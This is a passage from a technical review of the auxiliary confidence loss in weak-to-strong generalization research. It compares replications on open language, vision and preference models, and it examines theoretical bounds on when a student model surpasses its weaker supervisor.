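The task format can't explain the failure on ChatGPT preferences. The student in that task is a reward model that reads two responses to the same request and outputs the probability that a person preferred one over the other, so each question has two possible answers. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". They published no figures for this result, so it is unclear whether the loss made the students worse or had no effect.

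Making the task more familiar to the student worked better. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, good and bad responses alike, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. Adding perfect early stopping brought PGR to 30–40%, but that requires the correct answers.

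In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent this kind of comparison naturally or saliently. If so, the loss's failure is unsurprising, because there is little worth reinforcing in a student model that doesn't clearly represent which response people would prefer.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reports an image experiment in which AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, labelled the training data for probes on two much better vision models. The naively trained probes recovered about 58% and 42% of the performance gap. The vision models had learnt without any classification labels, so these results show that a student can surpass its supervisor without the kind of pretraining leakage that may have helped on the language tasks. The reported experiment did not use the confidence loss, so it provides no evidence for that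 method.

### Confidence, balancing and regularisation

The language experiments give good evidence that the loss improved large students and that these students copied fewer mistakes from the weak labels. They give much weaker evidence about which part of the loss was responsible, because it simultaneously rewards confident answers, reduces the influence of the weak labels and pushes the student to accept half of the answers in each batch.

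The balancing could give the loss an unfair advantage over naive finetuning. The test sets contain exactly as many correct answers as incorrect ones, and only the loss has this information built in. Burns and colleagues give no figures for the few settings where balancing helped significantly. A simple check would be to label as "correct" the half of the test answers that the naively finetuned students score highest. If the students' accuracy rose by much, part of the loss's advantage would come from the balancing.

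The loss might also work as ordinary regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its labels too closely. The standard forms that Burns and colleagues tried all failed, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A closer control would replace the student's hardened prediction with its unrounded probability, treated as a constant, so that the loss only reduced the influence of the weak labels. If the improvement then disappeared, hardening would be essential. Smoother confidence penalties gave poorer results, which suggests that not every way of rewarding confidence is enough.

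Even the comparison between model sizes is slightly confounded, because the largest students had a higher maximum weight on their own answers. Some of the difference between large and small students could come from that weight rather than from the models' knowledge. Training every student once with each maximum weight would settle this, but Burns and colleagues report no such comparison.

OpenAI kept the GPT-4 models private, so outside researchers have had to test the confidence loss on other models. EleutherAI did some of this testing on open models, comparing the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy and an entropy penalty.

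## Replications on other models and tasks

The auxiliary confidence loss achieved its best result on models that only OpenAI could train, where it raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. Other researchers have since tried the loss on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It usually helps on yes-or-no questions, but by much less, and results on other tasks are mixed.

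### EleutherAI's replication

In 2024, EleutherAI ran the closest replication of the original experiment, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong student. The team started with the 22 original language datasets, a second version of one of them, and two new datasets. They dropped the four on which every model was nearly perfect, leaving 21.

EleutherAI's setup differed from OpenAI's in some details. EleutherAI finetuned with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and made three passes through the data instead of at most two. The maximum weight on the student's own answers was 0.5, and the threshold was the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

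EleutherAI also scored its models by AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the answers, so a naively finetuned student isn't penalized for calling too many of them correct. If the confidence loss still gives better results, the reason can't be merely that it builds in the fact that half the answers are correct, which was a concern with the original comparison.

The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI tested the differences with a one-sided paired t-test (p = .135) and a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = .079), which ranks the differences by size. Neither result is significant at the usual .05 level, and EleutherAI calls the evidence for a positive effect weak.

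The loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it made no difference, at least that many wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. (That figure treats the datasets as independent, which they aren't quite, since two of them contain the same science questions.) The t-test and the Wilcoxon test give weaker evidence because they also take into account how large each difference was. For the Wilcoxon test to give a p-value of .079 with 16 wins, the five datasets where the loss did worse must mostly have been among those with the larger differences. The loss seems to have helped a little on many tasks and hurt rather more on a few, and people without correct answers to check against can't tell which kind of task they have.

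EleutherAI also tried two variants. One replaced the hardened term with an entropy penalty. The other, the confidence-window loss, uses only cross-entropy to the weak labels and skips any example on which the student is already confident, meaning that its probability is further from 0.5 than a set limit. EleutherAI set the limit at the median confidence of the weak labels. A student that gives an answer a probability of 0.02 is then not penalized for contradicting a weak label of 0.8, but the loss doesn't reinforce its answer either. Neither variant was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

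Other ways of relying on the student's own knowledge did no better. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers to the student's activations and used them to answer the test questions, to discard suspicious weak labels or to replace all the labels. All three generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggests that naive finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, in which case the confidence loss would have little to add.

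EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's plots by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. In that region, OpenAI's results also show little effect from the loss. The replication therefore agrees with the original paper at small scale but does not test the large effect. EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

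### A 14-billion-parameter student

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the loss with several other methods. They used a somewhat larger student, Qwen-14B, finetuned on labels from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense questions about a story (CosmosQA), all in OpenAI's yes-or-no format. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

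| Supervisor | Task | Supervisor's accuracy | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 |

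The loss helped in four of the six cases, made no real difference in one and hurt performance in one. On average, it raised PGR from 26% to 32%. The paper gives a single figure for each case, without error bars, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The confidence loss did harm on BoolQ when GPT-2 was the supervisor. GPT-2's labels were about as accurate there as on SciQ, but the naively finetuned student was only one point more accurate than GPT-2. The loss therefore had little worth reinforcing, and the student trained with it ended up less accurate than GPT-2. The student was capable of the task, since it reached 89.9% with correct labels. The loss helped on BoolQ too when the student was trained on the better labels from Qwen-1.8B.

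This also complicates the original finding that the loss helps most when the gap between the models is wide. The loss raised the average PGR by only 2 points with GPT-2 as supervisor, but by 10 with Qwen-1.8B. Three tasks are too few to establish the opposite pattern, which comes from BoolQ alone, but a wide gap was clearly not enough to produce a large gain.

The implementation may be partly to blame. Lang, Huang and Li built on OpenAI's released code and kept its default settings, and they describe a weight of usually 0.5. If they also kept the code's schedule, the weight jumped to its maximum early in training. A student with noisy labels would then have had little time to learn the task before its own guesses became half of its target. Rerunning the BoolQ case with the schedule from the paper would take little compute and would show whether the code's schedule contributed.

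The other losses did about as well as the confidence loss. The product loss, which OpenAI had found clearly inferior, averaged a PGR of 33% over the same six cases, and two losses based on other measures of the distance between predictions and labels also averaged 33% each. Unlike the confidence loss, one of these two, reverse KL, beat naive finetuning in all six cases.

Lang, Huang and Li's own method did best, at 45%. It trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When the predicted chance is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, which the method first adjusts towards the labels of similar questions. The method makes this choice separately for each question, whereas the confidence loss gives every question the same weight. However, the student needs correct answers from another dataset to learn what it knows,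 and the confidence loss doesn't use any. In a control with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the student trained on this extra task but didn't use it to choose labels. It averaged 42%, compared with 38% for the confidence loss and 52% for the full method, so the extra correct answers explain some, but not most, of the method's advantage over the confidence loss.

### Science questions and spoken commands

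The most favourable replication comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*. They mainly studied how to combine several weak supervisors, but they trained every student both with and without the confidence loss and ran each experiment three times.

The SciQ experiments used Qwen-7B as the student and five supervisors with between 0.8 and 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The strong ceiling was 89.8%.

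| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 71.7 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9 | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| TinyLlama | 73.1 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

The loss helped with all five supervisors, by two points on average, and raised the mean PGR from 0.52 to 0.63. Repeated runs had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the gain with TinyLlama is weak evidence by itself, but gains with all five supervisors are unlikely to be chance. The loss also helped in all six experiments that combined three or five supervisors.

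One of those combinations, the Bayesian method of the title, trains the student to estimate the spread of the supervisors' labels instead of a single label. With five supervisors and no confidence loss, it did no better than averaging the supervisors' losses (83.1% against 83.2%). With the confidence loss, which makes the student's own answers part of the target, it reached 86.6%, compared with 85.3% for averaging.

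In Cui and colleagues' formula, the hardened prediction is the class that the student favours, with no threshold that splits a batch in half. If they trained that way, the gains on SciQ did not depend on labelling half the answers as correct.

Their second task was slot filling, in which the model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out the relevant details, such as the name of a restaurant. The student was Llama-2-7B, the same five models supervised it, and the score gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right. This time the loss helped with only one of the five supervisors, OPT-1.3B. The score rose from 0.660 to 0.696, but the runs without the loss varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.059. With the other four supervisors, the loss lowered the score by 0.006 to 0.014. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, so the loss probably did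 nothing useful on this task.

The loss works differently on written answers than on classification, because the student makes a prediction for every token. Its hardened prediction is the token it gives the highest probability at that point. To build soft labels, Cui and colleagues had to convert probabilities between models that divide words into tokens differently. They took the probability of the target token from the supervisor and filled in the rest by rescaling the student's own predictions. The weak labels therefore already included some of the student's predictions before the confidence loss added more. The gap between supervisors and ceiling was also small, at 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left less room for any method to help.

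### Image classifiers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, applied the loss to image classification, where a small network labelled photographs for a larger one. They report gains over many older methods, but in most experiments the student also learnt from correct labels. That is a different problem, because the student no longer depends on the supervisor to learn what the task is. Seven comparisons used weak labels alone.

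Five of the pairs were tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Compared with ordinary training on the supervisor's soft labels, the confidence loss changed accuracy by between −0.08 and +1.16 percentage points. The largest gain came from the pair with the widest gap, a MobileNet-V2 with 66.9% accuracy supervising a ResNet50 that reached 80.4% when trained on correct labels. The loss raised this student's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.5% and its PGR from 48% to 56%. Across the five pairs, the average PGR rose from about 68% to 73%.

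These students were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained knowledge for the loss to bring out. The other two comparisons are closer to OpenAI's experiment because the student was pretrained on a million unlabelled photographs. The loss raised the student's accuracy from 82.32% to 82.38% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and from 71.57% to 71.73% on a dataset of plant and animal species. Gains this small are of little practical interest. The paper's formula uses the student's favoured class instead of a median threshold.

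The loss was less reliable on photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, although its formula comes from work on that problem. When a small network helped train a larger one on such data, the loss did worse than ordinary training on the small network's predictions in three of four cases. Guo and colleagues also varied the fixed weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that it noticeably affected the results.

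They therefore proposed a weight $\beta$ that adapts to each image. The idea was that a student should rely on its own answer more when it is confident. Their formula is

$$
\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big) + \exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))\big)}
$$

where $\hat f$ is the student's favoured class and $\hat f_w$ the supervisor's. Let $p$ be the student's probability for its own favoured class and $q$ its probability for the supervisor's. The cross-entropies are then $-\ln p$ and $-\ln q$, and the formula simplifies to

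$$
\beta = \frac{1/p}{1/p + 1/q} = \frac{q}{p+q}
$$

When student and supervisor agree, $p = q$ and the student's weight is 0.5. When they disagree, $q$ is smaller than $p$, so the student's weight is below 0.5 and falls as the student becomes more confident. For example, a student that gives its own answer 0.9 and the supervisor's answer 0.1 gets a weight of only 0.1. As printed, the formula therefore has the opposite of its intended effect.

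The adaptive version still beat the fixed weight in all seven comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. But it did badly on language tasks, averaging a PGR of 20% in Lang, Huang and Li's comparison, below both the fixed weight and naive finetuning. If they used the printed formula, this isn't very surprising, because the formula reinforces the answers that student and supervisor share and favors the supervisor's answers on the rest.

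### Preference data again

OpenAI reported that the loss didn't work on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of task with open models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on six public datasets of comparisons, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion supervised another with 8 billion.

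The experiments tested whether a student trained on one collection would still beat its supervisor on another collection covering the same quality, such as harmlessness. Students trained with the confidence loss behaved much like naively finetuned ones. Both could do well on new examples from their training collection but were unreliable on the others. For example, Qwen3 models trained with the loss on one harmlessness collection had a negative transfer score on another.

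In the same experiment, the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the original collection, which suggests that the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equally accurate. Le and colleagues rely more on simple differences in accuracy.

Their own remedy penalises the student when its activations drift too far from those of the pretrained model. Like the confidence loss, it is meant to preserve what the student learned before training on the weak labels, but it protects the student's representations instead of its current answers. It did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, including some on new collections, where the confidence loss was unstable. A student's current answers may already reflect the quirks of the collection it is training on, and reinforcing those answers would not remove the quirks.

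### Studies that use the loss without testing it

Some studies that train students with the confidence loss don't show whether it helps, because they include no runs without it for comparison. In the largest, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, following EleutherAI's set-up, and used the confidence loss in all 180 runs.

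To learn why some students gain more than others, the researchers measured how similar the supervisor's and student's predictions were before training, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Students gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the models, and it fell to −0.35 after controlling for those differences.

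On average, the supervisors were 4.1 points more accurate than the untrained students. Weak-to-strong training raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points and training on correct labels raised it by 11.2, giving a PGR of about 46%. To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues compared the students with both the supervisors and the strong ceilings. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling got right and the supervisor got wrong, and 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. They had therefore also learnt things from their supervisors that the ceilings had not learnt from correct labels.

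The confidence loss should raise the 71.9%, because it protects the student's own answers. It might well lower the 42.2%, because a student that keeps its own answers also learns less from a supervisor whose answers are better. These students were all trained with the loss, so its contribution is unknown. Running the same 180 experiments with the loss's weight set to zero would show whether it has these effects.

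In Anthropic's 2026 study of automated research, two of the company's researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work. They reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel, then reached 0.97 after five more days. The 0.23 came from a search over several methods, so it isn't a score for the confidence loss. The 0.97 doesn't show that the problem is solved in general, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

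*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does not include the auxiliary confidence loss in its comparisons. Several of its baselines have "confidence" in their names, but they use the supervisor's confidence to select which weak labels the student is trained on. The paper's own method trains a small network on the supervisor's activations to predict whether each label is correct, and keeps only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. On chess puzzles, a Qwen3-14B student trained on labels selected this way from a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor scored 44.1%, compared with 38.1% for randomly chosen weak labels and 39.9% for correct ones.

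This strong result comes from a different approach, which removes bad labels before training instead of helping the student resist them. That approach also needs correct answers from a related dataset. The two approaches could in principle be combined, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the training method fixed to isolate the effect of the choice of examples.

### Nobody has repeated the original gap

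OpenAI's models spanned seven orders of magnitude in compute, which by EleutherAI's rule corresponds to a student with about 3,000 times as many parameters as its supervisor. No one appears to have published a test of the confidence loss across a gap that large, either on open models or on current frontier models.

In the language experiments above, the largest size gap between supervisor and student is between GPT-2 and Qwen-14B. If the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the student was about 110 times as large. Most of the other students were only 5 to 16 times as large as their supervisors. In related work, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) trained a larger open model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on mathematics with supervisors of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But it used rounds of finetuning followed by preference learning, and its student was still at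 most about 35 times as large as its supervisor.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capability, because a recent small model can outperform an older large one. The accuracy gap between GPT-2 and Qwen-14B was wide, at 23 to 29 points on the three tasks. The loss still recovered only 61% of the gap in the best case, and it improved PGR by 15 points over naive finetuning, far less than the 55 points OpenAI reported at its largest gap. This is some evidence that a wide accuracy gap isn't enough to produce the large effect. The student may also need to have many more than 14 billion parameters, or to be trained with the higher maximum loss weight of 0.75 that OpenAI used only for its largest students.

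Outside researchers can now run a proper replication. By the same rough rule, GPT-2 supervising Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has released, would match the original gap. Training Llama without the loss, and with it at maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.75, would test the claim behind most of the interest in the method.

The table compares the loss with naive finetuning, or its nearest equivalent, in every study that tested it.

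| Study | Size of student relative to supervisor | Task | Implementation | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Up to about 3,000 times, by EleutherAI's rule | 22 yes-or-no language tasks | Batch median as threshold; maximum weight 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students | Median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap; slightly harmful for smaller students |
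| EleutherAI | 16 times | 21 yes-or-no language tasks | Median of the last 32 predictions; weight 0.5; LoRA | Better on 16 of 21 tasks, not statistically significant |
| Lang, Huang and Li | About 110 times | Three yes-or-no language tasks | OpenAI's released code; weight usually 0.5 | Average PGR from 24% to 26%; harmful on BoolQ |
| Lang, Huang and Li | 8 times | The same three tasks | The same | Average PGR from 28% to 38% |
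| Cui and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | Science questions | Student's favoured class; weight rises during training | Better with all five supervisors; average PGR from 52% to 63% |
| Cui and colleagues | 5 to 8 times | Slot filling | Student's favoured token; weight rises during training | Better with one supervisor of five; no change on average |
| Guo and colleagues | Small and large image networks, 3 to 14 points apart in accuracy | Image classification with weak labels only | Student's favoured class; fixed weight | Better in six of seven comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points |
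| Le and colleagues | 5 to 8 times | Preferences between responses | Confidence term added to the reward model's loss; LoRA | Similar to naive finetuning; unstable on new datasets |

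## Theories of why the loss should help

The auxiliary confidence loss produced a large gain on OpenAI's biggest models and small, uneven gains elsewhere. A good theory of when the loss works could explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published a theorem about the loss as Burns and colleagues define it, with hardened predictions, a batch threshold and a rising weight. The October 2025 paper *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves when a small neural network will surpass its supervisor, but leaves the loss for future work.

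Existing theory addresses the auxiliary loss only indirectly. Some theorems are about naive finetuning, some about repeated self-training, and others about losses that share one property with the auxiliary loss. They can still be informative, but only where the auxiliary loss meets their assumptions.

### Similar questions can correct one another

Suppose a supervisor mislabels one question but gets several similar ones right. A student that treats all of them alike can't fit every label, and it fits most of the labels by answering every question correctly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's theory of pseudolabel correction relies on the student being unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes for this reason. Earlier, in 2020, Colin Wei and colleagues analysed self-training under a related condition called expansion. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that their method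 also included a consistency loss.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Call two questions neighbours if the student represents them similarly and they have the same correct answer. Assume that the student always gives neighbours the same answer. Assume also that any set of mislabelled questions has at least $c$ times as many correctly labelled neighbours, with $c$ greater than 1. This second assumption is the expansion condition. If $s$ is the supervisor's accuracy and $D$ is the share of questions on which the student contradicts the weak label, then

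$$
\text{student error} \;\le\; \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,\big[\,D-(1-s)\,\big]
$$

To see why, let $U$ be the share of questions on which the student copies a mistake, and $L$ the share on which it rejects a correct label. A student that copies a mistake must also give the wrong answer to that question's neighbours, so $L \ge cU$. Its disagreement with the labels is $D = (1-s) - U + L$, which gives $U \le [D-(1-s)]/(c-1)$. The student's error is $U + L$, and substituting gives the bound.

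A perfect student disagrees with the weak labels on a fraction $1-s$ of the questions, and under these assumptions any student that makes mistakes disagrees with them more often. The student that fits the labels best is therefore the perfect one. With a supervisor that is 80% accurate and $c = 3$, a student that disagrees with 22% of the labels is wrong on at most 4% of the questions.

The auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee either assumption. It has no term that makes the student treat similar questions alike, and expansion depends on the supervisor's mistakes, which no loss for the student can change. For example, if the supervisor mislabels every question containing a double negative, those questions have few correctly labelled neighbours.

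Even where both assumptions hold, they explain the success of naive finetuning better than the extra benefit of the auxiliary loss. If a student gives the same probability $f$ to every question in a group of neighbours, the gradients for the group add up to those of a single question whose weak label is the group's average, so the earlier analysis of one prediction, with its two resting points, applies to the group. The table shows this for a group of ten questions whose correct answer is "Yes". When the supervisor is right about seven of them, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on those seven and 0.2 on the other three, for an average of 0.69. When it is right about only four, the average is 0.48.

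| Supervisor right on | Student's prediction before training | After naive finetuning | After training with a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.69, right | 0.92, right |
| 7 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.69, right | 0.17, wrong |
| 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.48, wrong | 0.87, right |
| 4 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.48, wrong | 0.12, wrong |

Naive finetuning already corrects the supervisor's mistakes in a group where the supervisor is mostly right. The auxiliary loss helps only in the third row, where the supervisor is mostly wrong and the student already leans the right way, which is also where expansion fails. The loss does harm in the second row, although the warm-up should make this less common.

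Real students can tell similar questions apart, so the loss could also help by preserving a correction that the student would otherwise lose to overfitting.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan also describe coverage expansion, in which a student learns to answer kinds of questions that the supervisor was too unsure about to label. This is less relevant here because the supervisor labelled every training question in OpenAI's main experiments.

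### Gain and misfit

*Quantifying the Gain* explains the student's improvement by what it fails to learn from its supervisor. The theorem is about tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's score. Let $T$, $W$ and $S$ be the true answers, the weak supervisor's answers and the trained student's answers, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

$$
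d(S,T) \;\le\; d(W,T) - d(S,W)
$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, the amount by which the student fails to fit the weak labels.

The theorem assumes three things. First, the set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer. Second, the set must include the true function. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels over the whole distribution of questions.

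The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Expanding the square gives

$$
d(W,T) = d(S,T) + d(S,W) + 2\,E\big[(T-S)(S-W)\big]
$$

Moving the student's answers a tiny step towards the truth gives a new function that, by convexity, the student could also have learnt. Since $S$ was already the closest to the weak labels, the new function can't be closer to them, so the last term is zero or more. Dropping that term gives the inequality.

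For example, suppose two essays both deserve a score of 5, but the supervisor gives them 3 and 9. The student's representation can't distinguish the essays, so it must give both the same score. The best fit to the supervisor's scores is 6. The student's average squared error is then 1, which is the supervisor's error of 10 minus the misfit of 9, as the theorem predicts.

This doesn't mean that a student should disagree with its supervisor as much as possible. Here are some other scores that the student could give:

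| Score for both essays | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the best fit | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 18 | 16 |

The theorem covers only the first row. The auxiliary loss is designed to move the student away from the best fit to the weak labels. Any such move increases misfit, whether it brings the student closer to the truth or takes it further away, so the theorem can't be used to tell whether the extra disagreement helps.

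The experiments with this theory also show that misfit can measure harm. In simulations where a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, the student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equalled its misfit. When the researchers swapped the networks, misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The same happened in the original arrangement when they used less data to train the networks' representations, because the larger network then learnt a worse representation than the smaller one and was the weaker model in practice.

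They also tried real data on the properties of molecules, with a pretrained model as the student and much smaller models as supervisors. They suggest subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and choosing the student with the lowest result. This method found the best student on two of the three datasets. On the third, it chose a student with an error of 5.00, when the best had 3.84.

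The predicted errors were less reliable. For the best student on one dataset, the predicted error (the supervisor's error minus the misfit) was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39. The paper attributes such results to the extra error terms that appear when the student can't represent the true function or has limited data. In the version of the theorem that includes these terms, the ones for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of weakly labeled examples, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

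An appendix to *Quantifying the Gain* discusses the auxiliary loss, but without a proof. It suggests that misfit should partly explain gains in classification too, and that additional terms in the loss seem necessary there. In the theorem's setting, misfit is always "in the correct direction", but the appendix acknowledges that the kind of disagreement may matter in other settings. This is important for yes-or-no questions, where the same level of student-supervisor agreement can go with very different accuracies.

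### Losses that favour the supervisor's confident labels

Later theorists extended the misfit inequality to classification. They replaced squared error with other measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probabilities $p$ and $q$ of "correct", this is

$$
\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}
$$

The order matters. Naive finetuning minimises KL from the weak label $w$ to the student's prediction $f$, because cross-entropy differs from $\text{KL}(w\,\|\,f)$ only by a constant. Reverse KL swaps them and minimises $\text{KL}(f\,\|\,w)$. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, prove that a student trained this way satisfies

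$$
\text{KL}(T\,\|\,S) \;\le\; \text{KL}(T\,\|\,W) - \text{KL}(S\,\|\,W)
$$

where each term is an average over questions. The assumptions match those of the squared-error theorem, and the student again improves by at least its misfit. If the student can fit the weak labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

Convexity is harder to satisfy for classifiers. A linear layer's raw scores form a convex set, but a classifier converts those scores into probabilities with $\sigma$, and averaging the probabilities of two such classifiers generally doesn't produce another classifier of the same form. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, raise this objection to the earlier proofs. OpenAI's main language experiments are even further from satisfying the assumption because they finetuned whole models.

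Yao and colleagues' intuition is that reverse KL makes a student concentrate on answers the supervisor is sure of and ignore its unreliable minor probabilities. This makes most sense with many possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one free probability, so it is more useful to compare how strongly each loss pulls the student. The gradients with respect to the student's logit $z$ are

$$
\begin{aligned}
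\text{cross-entropy:}\quad & f-w\\
\text{reverse KL:}\quad & f(1-f)\,(z-z_w)\\
\text{reverse cross-entropy:}\quad & -f(1-f)\,z_w
\end{aligned}
$$

where $z_w$ is the weak label's logit. Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction, so minimising it also rewards confidence. The table gives the pull towards a weak label of 0.8 for a student that disagrees. A negative number is a push away, and the auxiliary loss has a weight of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5.

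| Student's prediction | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Like the auxiliary loss, the reverse losses barely push a student that confidently disagrees with the supervisor toward the supervisor's answer. But they do push a hesitant student that way, whereas the auxiliary loss makes that student more confident in its own answer. With enough training on a single question, reverse KL would still bring the student to the weak label, and reverse cross-entropy would eventually make it certain of whichever answer the supervisor prefers.

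It also gives much more weight to confident labels. A weak label of 0.95 pulls the student almost 15 times as hard as a label of 0.55. With ordinary cross-entropy, the ratio is nine for a student at 0.5.

Yao and colleagues tested these losses on human and AI judgements about which of two responses was more helpful or harmless. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia, another family of small models, reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12.

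They also tried the auxiliary loss on the harmlessness data with GPT-2 models. It did slightly better than naive finetuning, and better still when they replaced its cross-entropy to the weak label with reverse cross-entropy. They used a weight of only 0.2 because their batches had 16 examples and they worried about instability. At that weight, a weak label can still overturn the student's answer if it gives that answer a probability below 0.375. At weights above 0.5, no weak label can overturn the student's answer, but the slight gain can't come from that protection because the weight was too low.

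### Does confidence itself help?

Xu and colleagues come closest to a theoretical argument for rewarding the student's confidence. They remove the assumptions of convexity and a perfectly capable student by averaging over many possible training runs instead of analysing one. In terms of KL, their theorem is

$$
E\big[\text{KL}(T\,\|\,S)\big] \;\le\; E\big[\text{KL}(T\,\|\,W)\big] - E\big[\text{KL}(S\,\|\,W)\big] + \epsilon
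$$

The last term, $\epsilon$, depends on how far the student's predictions are from those of an average supervisor. Different training data would have produced different supervisors, many of which could have led to the same student, and the average is taken over these on a logarithmic scale. If the student's predictions match this average, $\epsilon$ is zero and the student improves by exactly the amount that the individual supervisors vary around it.

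This clearly explains how a student can remove its supervisor's random errors, but it gives much less reason to expect that the student can remove systematic ones. If every small model makes the same mistake on some kind of question, averaging their answers won't correct it.

In one simplified regression example, the researchers prove that a very large student converges to the average supervisor. The guaranteed gain tends to $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ measures how much supervisors vary and $\gamma$ is the number of weakly labelled examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With 60 examples for every 100 dimensions, the gain is at least $0.4B$, and this minimum shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In this example, a larger student makes some gain more certain but not larger.

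To connect the theorem to the auxiliary loss, Xu and colleagues rewrite it with cross-entropy:

$$
E[\text{CE}_S] \;\le\; E[\text{CE}_W] - E[\text{RCE}] + E[H(S)] + \epsilon
$$

$\text{CE}_S$ and $\text{CE}_W$ are the student's and supervisor's losses against the true answers, RCE is the reverse cross-entropy between student and supervisor, and $H(S)$ is the entropy of the student's predictions. Since $H(S)$ has a plus sign, they conclude that a more confident student is more likely to surpass its supervisor, and they cite the auxiliary loss as a way to encourage confidence.

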